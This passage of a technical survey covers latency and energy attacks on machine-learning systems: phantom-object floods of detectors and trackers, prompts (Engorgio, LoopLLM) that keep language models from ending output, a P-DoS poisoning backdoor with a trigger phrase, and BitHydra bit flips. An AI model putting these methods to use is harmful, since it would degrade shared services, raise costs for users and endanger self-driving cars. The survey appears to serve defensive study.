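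Huang and colleagues also sent 100 attack prompts and 100 ordinary prompts of equal length to commercial services. On Mixtral-8x7B, the average time to first token was 4.9 times as long for the attack prompts, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 3.06. Imbalance between experts can slow Mixtral by a factor of at most four, however many GPUs share its experts, so it can't explain an average of 4.9 by itself. Chance and delays elsewhere in the service may have contributed. The 2.48 measured in the controlled laboratory test is therefore better evidence of the routing's effect.

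The attack should raise energy use less than it raises latency. The GPUs perform the same number of operations in total, and the idle ones use extra energy mainly because they draw static power for longer.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up text generation, which normally takes one forward pass of the model for each token. A small, fast model drafts several tokens. The large model then checks the draft in one forward pass, keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and adds one more. Checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because fetching the large model's weights from memory takes up most of the pass.

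Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time, and each token takes 5% of a forward pass of the large model. A round then takes 1 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 passes.

| Drafted tokens accepted | Tokens gained per round | Cost per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 |

If the large model usually accepts two drafted tokens per round, an attacker whose text makes it reject every draft triples the work per token. But generating the text is then only 20% slower than it would be without drafts, and an operator who notices that the drafts keep failing can stop making them. The large model still produces one token per round, so rejecting drafts doesn't by itself make the answer longer. An attacker therefore probably gains less by targeting speculative decoding than by lengthening the output. The loss could be greater on a busy server, where checking failed drafts takes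 up arithmetic capacity that other requests could have used.

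## Why do some images slow object detectors and trackers?

An object detector finds the cars, pedestrians and signs in an image and draws a box around each one. Its network does about the same amount of work on every image, but a later step compares the boxes with one another and takes longer on images that produce more boxes. An attacker can slow this step by making the network report thousands of objects that aren't there. These false objects can also slow a tracker that follows objects from one video frame to the next.

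### How a detector removes duplicate boxes

Most published attacks target YOLO, a family of fast detectors. YOLOv5 produces about 25,000 candidate boxes for every 640-by-640-pixel image. Each box has a score for how likely it is to contain an object and a score for every class of object. The detector multiplies the object score by the highest class score and discards the box if the result is below a threshold, typically 0.25. In an ordinary street scene, about 100 boxes remain, often several for the same car.

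Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates:

1. Sort the candidates by confidence.
2. Keep the most confident one and compare it with all the others.
3. Discard every candidate of the same class that overlaps it too much.
4. Repeat with the most confident candidate left, until none remain.

The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so their overlap is 0.67. With a typical limit of 0.45, NMS removes one. If the shift is 5 pixels, the overlap is 50 / 150 = 0.33 and both boxes stay.

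When no boxes overlap, NMS discards nothing and has to compare every pair. For *n* candidates, that takes

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

comparisons, the same formula as for colliding items in a hash table. For 100 candidates it gives 4,950 comparisons, and for 19,000 it gives about 180 million, or 36,000 times as many.

Measured NMS time grows far less than the number of comparisons. *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi) describes Groundswell, the attack that raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. NMS time rose only 18-fold, from 1.7 to 30.7 milliseconds. A GPU compares many pairs at once, and with few candidates it spends nearly all the time on fixed overhead. If comparisons account for the whole increase, the GPU made about 6 billion per second, and those for the original image took less than a microsecond. *Overload*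 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats NMS time as constant up to some number of candidates, and above that as proportional to the square of the number of candidates.

### Filling an image with phantom objects

In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) first tried the original sponge attack on YOLO, but it failed because nearly all of the network's activations were already non-zero. They then targeted NMS with a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every frame of a video. The pattern is designed to raise the confidence of candidates below the threshold, shrink the boxes so that fewer overlap, and keep the detector's original boxes in place.

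Preserving the original objects conflicts with adding more candidates. In street scenes, a version of the attack that balanced the two aims sent 9,000 candidates to NMS and increased total time by 45%, while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. This version placed most phantoms near the edges of the image, where real objects are rare. A version that ignored the original objects produced 19,200 candidates but preserved only 18% of the objects. On video, this second version raised the time per frame from 24.7 to 62.2 milliseconds, or from about 40 frames per second to 16. Random noise of the same strength had no such effect.

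Overload drops the last two aims and only raises confidence. The rationale is that NMS's running time depends much more on how many candidates enter than on how many survive. In tests with artificial boxes, NMS took about twice as long when every box survived as when all the boxes were identical. Going from few candidates to many could multiply the time by 20. The simpler objective also reduces the computation needed for the search, but preparing 16 images still took three minutes on a data-centre GPU, which is too slow for live video.

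The effect depends heavily on the hardware. These are average times per image with YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLOv5:

| GPU | Ordinary images | Overload images | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 |
| A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 |
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10.0 |

The Jetson NX is a small computer for robots and cameras, and its GPU is much weaker than the others.

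Groundswell uses a universal perturbation again, but preserves real objects more cheaply. Xia and colleagues noticed that in images from car cameras, a horizontal band covering 30% of the picture contains over 71% of the objects. They leave a middle band untouched and put phantoms only above and below it. The search widens or narrows the band until it contains the share of objects the attacker wants to preserve. In the table, recall is the share of originally detected objects that the detector still finds:

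| Detector | Setting | Candidates | NMS time | Total time | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | No attack | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | Most aggressive | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| YOLOv5s | Least noticeable | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |
| YOLOv8s | No attack | 52 | 1.5 ms | 12.8 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv8s | Most aggressive | 6,400 | 5.2 ms | 18.2 ms | 21% |
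| YOLOv11s | No attack | 50 | 1.6 ms | 15.3 ms | 100% |
| YOLOv11s | Most aggressive | 7,500 | 6.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 9% |

The newer detectors slowed by only about 40%, mainly because they produce fewer candidates. YOLOv8 passes at most about 8,000 to NMS.

At 18% recall, a car misses about four of every five objects. That endangers it even if each frame arrives on time, so the delay may be the smaller problem. Phantom Sponges achieved nearly the same trade-off between delay and recall in Xia and colleagues' tests, so Groundswell's main advantage is that its search takes a fifth of the time.

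Attackers can also target NMS without changing the image. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that slowed a detector by up to 20.4 times by flipping 31 bits in its stored parameters.

### How false objects accumulate in a tracker

A self-driving car has to recognize that the pedestrian in one frame is the same person as in the last, so a tracker keeps a list of objects, called tracks. For each frame, it predicts where every track should be and matches these predictions to the new detections. With *T* tracks and *D* detections, it has to compare *T* × *D* pairs, and finding the best overall match can take even more work.

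Many detectors limit the number of boxes they report per frame, which limits *D* but not *T*. When an object disappears, the tracker keeps its track for a set number of frames in case the object returns, as a pedestrian might after walking behind a parked van.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SlowTrack*, exploit this delay. Suppose a detector reports at most 100 objects per frame, and a tracker accepts a new object after two consecutive frames and keeps a lost one for 30. The attack divides the image into ten regions and works as follows:

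1. Show 100 phantoms in the first region for two frames, so that the tracker accepts them.
2. Move on to the next region and do the same. The tracker can't match the new phantoms to the old ones, so it adds 100 tracks and keeps the earlier ones as lost.
3. After 20 frames, the tracker has 1,000 false tracks, although the detector never reported more than 100 objects at once.
4. Show each region's phantoms again for one frame before their 30 frames run out, so that the tracker never deletes them.

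The tracker now has to compare 100,000 pairs per frame instead of 10,000.

According to Gu and colleagues, SlowTrack made tracking 453.8 times slower on average across four perception systems, and the whole pipeline 28.4 times slower. The second factor is smaller because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time. They also cite a test on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the Jetson NX, in which the attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds, a factor of 43. The attack also made tracking less accurate, lowering a standard accuracy score from 57 to 1.

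Ma and colleagues then tested the attack on Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, in a driving simulator. The abstract of *SlowTrack* reports a crash rate of about 95%, while the introduction reports 70%, averaged over two scenarios. Both report about 30% for earlier attacks on detectors. The attacker could alter every pixel the camera delivered.

### Projecting phantoms onto real surfaces

An attacker outside the car can't change the pixels of the sky. They could use a printed patch, but it would have to be very large or very close to the camera to create enough phantoms. In one earlier attempt, the detector took 0.03 seconds with or without the printed patch.

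*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a projector instead, which an attacker could mount on a nearby car or a drone. The projector can change its pattern from frame to frame, but it reaches only some surfaces, so it can create far fewer phantoms than a digital attack. With so few phantoms, SlowTrack's method is counterproductive. *SlowPerception* models tracking work as the number of detections times the square of the number of tracks. Suppose a projector can create 120 phantoms in total. If all appear in every frame, the work is 120 × 120² = 1,728,000 units. If the attacker splits them among four regions and shows 30 at a time, there are still 120 tracks, but the work falls to 30 × 120² = 432,000 units.

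The new attack instead varies the shapes of the phantoms it projects onto the available surfaces. It caused an average latency of 2.5 seconds in what the paper calls physical-world settings, about ten times that of Phantom Sponges and nine times that of SlowTrack. The tests included both real projections and simulated ones on two collections of driving images, so the average may cover both.

The paper's best-known figure, a 97% success rate at causing collisions and stop-sign violations, comes entirely from driving simulators. Earlier attacks succeeded 0% of the time in the same tests. The contrast with SlowTrack's own crash rate shows how much that rate depended on control over the whole image.

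Muller, Song and colleagues developed another projector attack, DetStorm, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. Gu and colleagues report that it increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. When Xia and colleagues ran DetStorm digitally against YOLOv5s on a desktop GPU, the detector took only 41.1 milliseconds per frame. Delays of several seconds must therefore come mostly from slower hardware, different software or the stages after the detector.

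Groundswell also proposes a projector or a sticker on the camera lens, but tests the attack only digitally. Lighting could be an obstacle, since darkening the images by a fifth of the full brightness range cut the number of candidates from about 15,500 to 6,100. Training the pattern on images of varying brightness raised the count for darkened images to about 9,600.

### Are these attacks practical?

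*Latency NMS Attacks* (Monteuuis et al., 2025) introduces EVADE, a framework for testing attacks under realistic conditions, and applies it to Phantom Sponges, its enhanced version *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Overload, and Daedalus, an older attack that floods detectors with false objects. The paper tests these attacks on 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms and 3 datasets, and concludes that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy".

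The attacks did not work on versions or sizes of YOLO other than the one they were designed for, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the victim uses. They still worked after conversion to other file formats, and Overload also worked on models with reduced numerical precision.

Phantom Sponges had already shown that these attacks can transfer poorly between models. A pattern made for YOLOv5 produced only 10 candidates on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, fewer than an ordinary image does. Training one pattern on all three models together produced more than 11,000 candidates on each, so an attacker who can narrow the target down to a few models doesn't need to know which one it is. Xia and colleagues add that poor transfer does little to protect public models, which some self-driving software runs.

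Monteuuis and colleagues also found that universal patterns stopped working on a different dataset, even when both datasets contained driving scenes. In the *Phantom Sponges* video test, however, a pattern trained on one collection of driving images slowed the detector on clips from another. That test used the most aggressive setting, which may explain the difference.

The other reason is that the delays are short. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with artificial sets of boxes and compared the results with budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds for the tasks that use the detections. On a GPU, no attack could produce enough candidates to exceed these budgets. On an ordinary processor, NMS could take up to 2 seconds when YOLOv5 was attacked, but it stayed under 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8 because that model passes fewer candidates to NMS. They calculated these results from timing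 curves rather than measuring every attack on every platform.

Overload's 230 milliseconds on the Jetson NX would exceed the stricter of these budgets, so the conclusion may not hold for weak GPUs. The conclusion also depends on which budget is right. Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds exceeds the 30-millisecond limit that Xia and colleagues use, but is well within 100 milliseconds. Gu and colleagues note that no single deadline suits all self-driving cars, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the rest of the system. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 36 centimetres in the 26 milliseconds that Groundswell adds, and 35 metres in the 2.5 seconds reported for SlowPerception.

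EVADE's evidence on defences is weaker because it counts the boxes that leave NMS. The widely used Ultralytics software runs NMS on all the candidates and only then cuts the result to a maximum length, 300 boxes by default. When Monteuuis and colleagues lowered this limit to 10, the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 on ordinary images. But the limit itself keeps the count from exceeding 10, and it doesn't reduce the work NMS does. If 19,000 candidates go in, NMS makes the same comparisons whether the software then reports 300 boxes or 10.

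Such a limit is an emission cap, which restricts what leaves a stage. Reducing the work of NMS itself requires an admission cap on what enters it. The box count shows that the next stage receives fewer detections per frame. This gives a tracker some protection, but false tracks can still accumulate over many frames, and Gu and colleagues report that SlowTrack still worked with a limit of 500 detections. EVADE did not test attacks on trackers, so its conclusion applies only to NMS.

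### Detectors without suppression

Some newer detectors don't need NMS because they are trained to produce one box per object. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 work this way, as does RT-DETR, which always makes 300 predictions. Phantom objects can't slow these detectors, but they can still slow the tracker that receives them.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, demonstrated this on a Jetson AGX Orin with real driving footage. Their objective rewards two things: the number of detections above the confidence threshold, and how widely they are spread across the image, since phantoms far apart become separate tracks. As in sponge poisoning, a smooth function replaces the exact count. Each prediction with confidence *c* contributes

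1 / (1 + e^(−50(*c* − 0.25))).

This is close to 0 for predictions well below the threshold of 0.25 and close to 1 for those well above it. A prediction at 0.24 contributes 0.38 and one at 0.26 contributes 0.62, so the search raises the total by pushing candidates over the threshold.

The attack adds one fixed pattern to every frame. The researchers varied how far it may change each colour value, on a scale of 255 levels. They regard 8 levels as the realistic limit for a change people won't notice, and 32 as a stress test. The table gives the total time for detection and tracking relative to unaltered frames, with the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline in brackets:

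| Detector | Tracker | 8 levels | 16 levels | 32 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 (0%) | 1.41 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 (0%) | 1.51 (14%) | 2.19 (78%) |

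The detectors' running time never changed by more than 1%, so all of the increase came from tracking. At the realistic limit, the slowdown was measurable but caused no missed deadlines with these trackers. Tracking with YOLO26 stopped getting slower after 16 levels because the pattern added few further phantoms. YOLO26 produced 88 detections per frame at 16 levels and 98 at 32, while YOLOv10 went from 65 to 238.

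RT-DETR's factors are small partly because its slow network takes up most of the total time. In a separate run at 8 levels, a different pattern raised its detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame and more than doubled tracking time, but total time rose by only 22%.

Even a small slowdown can make a system miss its deadlines. A third tracker, BoT-SORT, first corrects for camera movement, which takes 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the detector's output. With YOLOv10 at 8 levels, its total time rose by only 14%, but 12% of frames missed the deadline because the system had little time to spare.

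As a defence, the researchers put an admission cap between detector and tracker that lets through only the most confident detections. They tested it with ByteTrack at 8 levels:

| Detector | Cap per frame | Ordinary detections kept | Total time under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 |
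| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 |

The cap that nearly eliminates RT-DETR's slowdown also discards 58% of the detections in frames without an attack. That is a large loss for preventing an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. A cap of 40 discards almost no detections in those frames and should help much more against a stronger flood, but the researchers didn't test it at 16 or 32 levels. They also didn't measure how many of the discarded detections were real objects or how much the cap reduces tracking accuracy.

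The cap has two other weaknesses. If it allows ten detections per frame and the tracker keeps lost objects for 30 frames, an attacker could still build up about 300 tracks, so other proposals such as TrackShield add limits inside the tracker. The cap also keeps the most confident detections, so an attacker who gives the phantoms higher confidence than the real objects could make it discard the real ones.

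## Why does the cost of generated text depend on the input?

The energy and time needed to generate text depend mainly on how many tokens the model produces, which an attacker can influence through the content of the input. The attacker can increase energy and time by at most a factor of roughly the configured maximum length divided by the length of a usual answer.

### The generation loop

A model handles a request in four steps:

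1. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens.
2. The model reads all of these tokens in one forward pass and calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries.
3. The software picks one token, adds it to the output and runs the model again to get the next one.
4. The loop stops when the software picks the end-of-sequence token or the text reaches the maximum length.

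Translation models usually have an encoder, which reads the source text once, and a decoder, which runs the generation loop. Most chat models have only a decoder, which reads the prompt and its own output as one continuous text.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and joins pairs that often occurred together in a large collection of text. Common words become one token, while rare words remain split into several. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten, becomes 4 tokens, but the misspelling "athazagoraphpbia" becomes 7. A string of 16 characters that alternates letters and slashes becomes 16 tokens. Tokenization can therefore multiply the amount of input the model has to process, but for ordinary characters the number of tokens can hardly exceed the number of characters.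 The size of the input does not limit the length of the output in this way.

### What each additional token costs

To choose the next token, the model compares the newest token with all the earlier ones in every layer. Each layer needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value. These don't change once the model has calculated them, so servers store them in the KV cache.

Suppose the prompt has *P* tokens and the answer has *N*. With the cache, the model processes the prompt once and then one new token per step:

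*P* + *N* − 1 tokens in total.

Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again at every step:

*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 tokens in total.

To generate a 100-token answer from a 20-token prompt, the model processes a total of 119 tokens with the key-value cache and 6,950 without it. For a 1,000-token answer to the same prompt, it processes 1,019 tokens with the cache and 519,500 without it.

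Even with the cache, each step takes more work than the last, because the newest token has to be compared with more earlier tokens. Gu and colleagues note that the added work per step grows about linearly with the length of the text, and that fetching data from memory often accounts for most of it. Suppose a model has 16 gigabytes of weights and 32 layers, and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for every token. After 2,000 tokens, the cache holds about 260 megabytes, less than 2% of the size of the weights, which the chip has to fetch at every step anyway. After 100,000 tokens, the cache holds 13 gigabytes, and the chip has to fetch nearly twice as much data per step as at the start.

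For answers of a few hundred tokens, total energy use and generation time are therefore close to proportional to output length. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured an approximately linear relationship for both in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*.

### Sponge examples for translation models

Shumailov and colleagues tested several translation models with inputs of size 15, using the same kind of genetic search as for images. An English-to-German model used an average of 8.6 joules of GPU energy on ordinary text, 13.3 joules (1.55 times as much) on random strings, and 239 joules (27.8 times as much) on sponge examples. Translation time rose from 0.09 to 2.09 seconds.

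They then sent sponge examples made for this model to three others. The table shows GPU energy relative to ordinary text:

| Target model | Random text | Sponge examples made for the target | Sponge examples made for the 2016 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2016 | 1.55 | 27.84 | – |
| English–French, 2014 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 2.81 |
| English–German, 2018 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 1.75 |
| English–Russian, 2019 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 2.68 |

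Most of the 25- to 30-fold increases must come from output that is much longer than usual. Inefficient tokenization can't explain them by itself, because an ordinary input of this size already needs several tokens and the worst needs about 15. On the French model, the search apparently didn't find an input that produced such long output.

The last column is close to the first, so an attacker who reuses sponge examples on an unseen model gains little more than one who sends random text. This suggests that awkward tokenization carries over between models, while the inputs that keep a model from stopping are specific to that model. The comparison is approximate because the two columns come from separate experiments with different measurements of ordinary text. Shumailov and colleagues compare random text to barrage jamming, which drowns out radio signals with noise. Sending random text is a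 weak attack, but it requires no search and no access to the model.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

The attack on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, used only response times. Shumailov and colleagues made every text 50 characters long, although the service accepted up to 10,000. They started with a pool of 500 texts and ran the search for 50 rounds, sending one text at a time. They ran the whole search four times in a row.

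All four runs found texts that took far longer to translate than ordinary ones, up to about six seconds compared with a mean of one millisecond. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9, so the scores would not have warned the operator.

Response times varied from round to round, which did not happen on the researchers' own hardware. They suspect that Azure cached translations. If so, a text that was slow at first came back almost instantly when it was repeated, and the search had to keep finding new slow texts. A cache would also limit an attacker who kept sending the same text.

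An ordinary translation took 90 milliseconds on the researchers' own GPU, even with a shorter input. If Azure had also taken 90 milliseconds, the same six seconds would have been only a 67-fold increase. Caching or faster hardware might explain Azure's one-millisecond mean, but the researchers had no information about either.

The researchers paid for the service and sent about 200,000 queries. They ran the test at night in the data centre's time zone, then reported the problem to Microsoft and shared a draft of their paper.

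### One changed character

An attacker can also slow a model by making a small change to an ordinary sentence. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) inserted a single "b" into a German word and sent the sentence to a public translation model. The translation took 20.4 seconds instead of 0.9, about 23 times as long.

They then examined how developers limit the loop. Of 1,455 translation models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, 1,370 had a maximum length between 500 and 600 tokens. None of the configuration files set a time limit, which would depend on the hardware. For comparison, in a collection of United Nations documents, English translations of French sentences had a median length of 24 and a maximum of 97, and Russian translations of Chinese sentences had a median of 42 and a maximum of 180.

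These numbers show how much an attacker can gain. Suppose reading the input costs *A*, each output token costs *B*, a usual answer has *N* tokens, and the limit is *L*. Then

amplification factor ≤ (*A* + *L* × *B*) / (*A* + *N* × *B*) ≤ *L* / *N*.

If an attack extends the output to a limit of 512 tokens, computation increases by an estimated factor of about 21 for a translation that would normally be 24 tokens long, and about 12 for one of 42 tokens. The true factor can be somewhat higher if the attack also increases the number of input tokens, or if later steps take more computation than earlier ones.

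Chen and colleagues argue that a low length limit is impractical, because a limit equal to the median length would cut off half of all translations. But a limit of 200 would have covered every sentence in the five language pairs they list and reduced the attacker's maximum gain by more than half.

NMTSloth is a white-box attack. At each output position, it adds the probability of the end-of-sequence token to the probability of the token the model currently chooses. It then uses gradients to find the input token that most affects the average of these sums. It includes the second probability because a sentence that continues in the same words tends to end in the same place. The attack then tries many small changes to that input token and keeps the one that gives the longest output. A ten-letter word has 11 places to insert one of 62 letters and digits, which makes 682 candidates.

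The table shows how many times as many output steps the models needed after a single change, averaged over 1,000 sentences:

| Model | Limit | One character inserted | One token replaced | One word replaced, same sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 6.64 | 27.98 | 2.42 |
| AllenAI | 200 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| Google T5 | 200 | 2.69 | 4.07 | 1.78 |

The model with the highest limit also had by far the largest increase. On T5, the factor reached 4.29 with two replaced tokens and stayed there with three, so the attack had probably reached the limit. Methods designed to cause wrong translations increased the number of steps by less than 20% on every model.

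The study's best-known result, a latency increase of 85 to 3,153%, includes only the most effective type of change for each model. The least effective type raised AllenAI's latency by 27%.

### Larger language models

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble on*, found that these earlier methods worked poorly on most chat models. Such models are less affected by misspellings, and they often sample the next token at random according to its probability, so one unexpected token can lead to a normal ending.

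The Engorgio attack searches for a 32-token prompt that makes the end-of-sequence token improbable at every position. Because a prompt can't change gradually as an image can, Engorgio begins with a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary at each position and adjusts the proportions until one token dominates each blend. It optimises the prompt and the expected output together. A second term in the objective rewards text to which the model assigns high probability, which makes the real output more likely to follow the expected one.

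Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The lengths in the table include the prompt:

| Model | Limit | Usual length | Length with Engorgio | Factor | Limit / usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha 7B | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 2,048 | 622 | 2,019 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Koala 7B | 1,024 | 358 | 1,024 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 1,024 | 313 | 789 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
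| LLaMA 2 7B | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The attack came close to the limit on most models, so the limit largely determined the factor. With a limit of 1,024, Samantha's factor was only 4.1. LLaMA 2 was not trained to give concise answers and already reached the limit on 69% of ordinary prompts, so it had little room for an increase.

Engorgio is less reliable at higher temperatures, a setting that makes the software choose tokens more randomly. At a temperature of 0.1, 98% of outputs from the chat model StableLM reached the limit, but at 0.7 only 33% did. Adding a plain request for a long answer before the prompt raised the 33% to 83%. Dong and colleagues also attacked a StableLM service they had set up on rented GPUs, and found that one attacker among ten users delayed the others considerably.

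It is hard to suppress the end-of-sequence token for long. If it has the same probability *p* at every step, the chance of generating 2,000 tokens without stopping is (1 − *p*)^2000, and for this to be at least 90%, *p* has to be below about 1 in 19,000. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoopLLM* that an input loses its influence over when the output ends as the output grows. Instead of trying to suppress the token, they search for prompts that make the model repeat itself. Once the same passage has appeared several times, another repetition becomes the most likely continuation, so the loop sustains itself. *Breaking the Loop* (2025) describes the same behaviour in many mainstream models and compares it to an infinite loop in an ordinary program.

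Li and colleagues' prompts made 12 open models and 2 commercial ones generate over 90% of their maximum output length, compared with 20% for earlier attacks. They also combined gradients from several models to find prompts that work on unseen ones. This improved transfer to DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 40% over earlier methods.

Other groups got weaker results when they repeated these attacks. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BitHydra*, ran Engorgio with a limit of 2,048 tokens. It drove 89% of outputs to the limit on LLaMA 2 but only 10% on Vicuna. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, compared several attacks on 50 everyday requests, again with a limit of 2,048:

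| Attack | Generated tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Engorgio | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Fixed instruction to give a long answer | 2.73 | 1.69 |
| LoopLLM | 2.84 | 2.18 |

Engorgio made the answers shorter, and LoopLLM generated hardly more tokens than a simple, unoptimised instruction. Ordinary answers had about 326 tokens and could have been 6.3 times as long. Researchers may tune other attacks less carefully than their own, but the results show that how well these prompts work depends on the model and its settings.

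Li and colleagues tested two commercial models, both released before 2026, and the open models in these experiments are also older and mostly small. The loop works the same way in newer models, and their higher output limits allow a larger increase. These experiments don't show how easily an attacker can keep the leading models of late 2026 from stopping.

### Images that lengthen the answer

Models that accept both images and text generate their answers with the same loop, so an image can lengthen the output too. Gao and colleagues altered photographs by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. Their objective has three parts:

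- It lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position.
- It makes the probabilities of the other tokens more equal, so that the model departs from its usual description.
- It makes the model's internal representations of the generated tokens more different from one another.

They tested 1,000 photographs from each of two collections on four models, with a limit of 512 tokens. These are the results for one collection:

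| Model | Usual caption | Caption under attack | Length factor | Energy factor | Limit / usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 tokens | 318.7 tokens | 31.8 | 42.8 | 51 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 tokens | 226.7 tokens | 25.7 | 20.0 | 58 |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 tokens | 140.4 tokens | 2.2 | 2.1 | 8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 tokens | 321.4 tokens | 7.1 | 6.4 | 11 |

The paper reports an average increase of 7.87 times for this collection. This is the average length under attack divided by the average usual length, so the two models with long captions influence it most. The average of the four separate factors is 16.7.

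On BLIP-2, the first part of the objective alone produced captions of 119 tokens, the second alone produced 140, and all three parts together produced 227. The longer captions were less accurate. On BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture rose from 11% to 80%, which a user would probably notice.

None of the averages came near the limit of 512. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) combines suppressing the end-of-sequence token with repetition, which LoopLLM also relies on for text. It reached the limit in every setting the researchers tested, while the earlier method never reached it.

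### Long output built into the model

When a provider charges by the token, whoever sends a prompt that produces a long answer pays for it. Yan and colleagues point out that in 2025 OpenAI charged $40 per million output tokens for o3, four times the price of input tokens. An attacker who changes the model can shift this cost to other users or the operator.

An attacker can make a model generate longer answers by poisoning its training data. The P-DoS attack adds a small share of training examples that pair a trigger phrase with an extremely long answer. The model behaves normally until a prompt contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues poisoned 1% of the examples and sent only prompts with the trigger. A version that teaches the model to repeat itself generated 6.29 times as many tokens as the original model and took 9.51 times as long, so practically every answer ran to the length limit.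 However, another version took three times as long as the original while generating almost the same number of tokens, so something other than output length must have slowed the poisoned models in this test.

The trigger also limits the damage. If a share *s* of all requests contain the trigger and each generates *k* times as many tokens as an ordinary request, the total number of tokens rises by a factor of about 1 + *s* × (*k* − 1). When a tenth of the requests contained the trigger, the measured increase was 1.5 times.

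BitHydra, the attack by Yan and colleagues, needs no trigger. It flips one to four bits in the model's weights while they are in memory. The model calculates a score for the end-of-sequence token by multiplying a list of weights by its current activations and adding up the results. BitHydra changes only this list, so all other tokens keep their scores and their probabilities relative to one another, which helps the text stay fluent.

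One bit can be enough because the weights are stored as 8-bit numbers. The highest bit determines the sign, so flipping it turns 5 into −123. If the activation multiplied by that weight is usually large and positive, the score of the end-of-sequence token falls at almost every step.

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, using 100 everyday prompts. On every model, 90 to 100% of the answers reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Flipping one bit in Llama 3 8B raised its average answer length from 260 tokens to 2,048. A small DeepSeek reasoning model also reached the limit every time, but its usual answers were already 1,117 tokens long, so their length increased by a factor of only 1.8. In several cases, the output also contained hidden instructions from the models' operators.

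The attacker has to know the model's weights and run programs on the same physical server. They could then use Rowhammer, a technique that reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighbouring rows flip. An attacker might meet both conditions if a company runs a public model on a shared cloud server, but would not if the company uses its own hardware.

FragToken, published in September 2026, increases the computation needed to generate a text without making the text longer. The tokenizer always splits a given text in the same way, but many other token sequences produce the same text. A model could write "unhappy" as one token or as "un" followed by "happy", and the reader would see no difference. Models normally produce the shorter sequence because they saw it in training. Wang and colleagues imagine a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a customer so that it tends to produce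 longer sequences.

They first trained a model on answers split into the smallest possible pieces. It used 4.11 times as many tokens, but its average accuracy on three tests fell from 82% to 72%. FragToken is more careful:

1. It uses answers that the original model wrote, so that only the splitting is new.
2. It splits each answer completely and compares the lengths. If the split version is *R* times as long, the target is normally 1 + 0.5 × (*R* − 1) times the original length. For the average *R* of 4.55, this is about 2.8.
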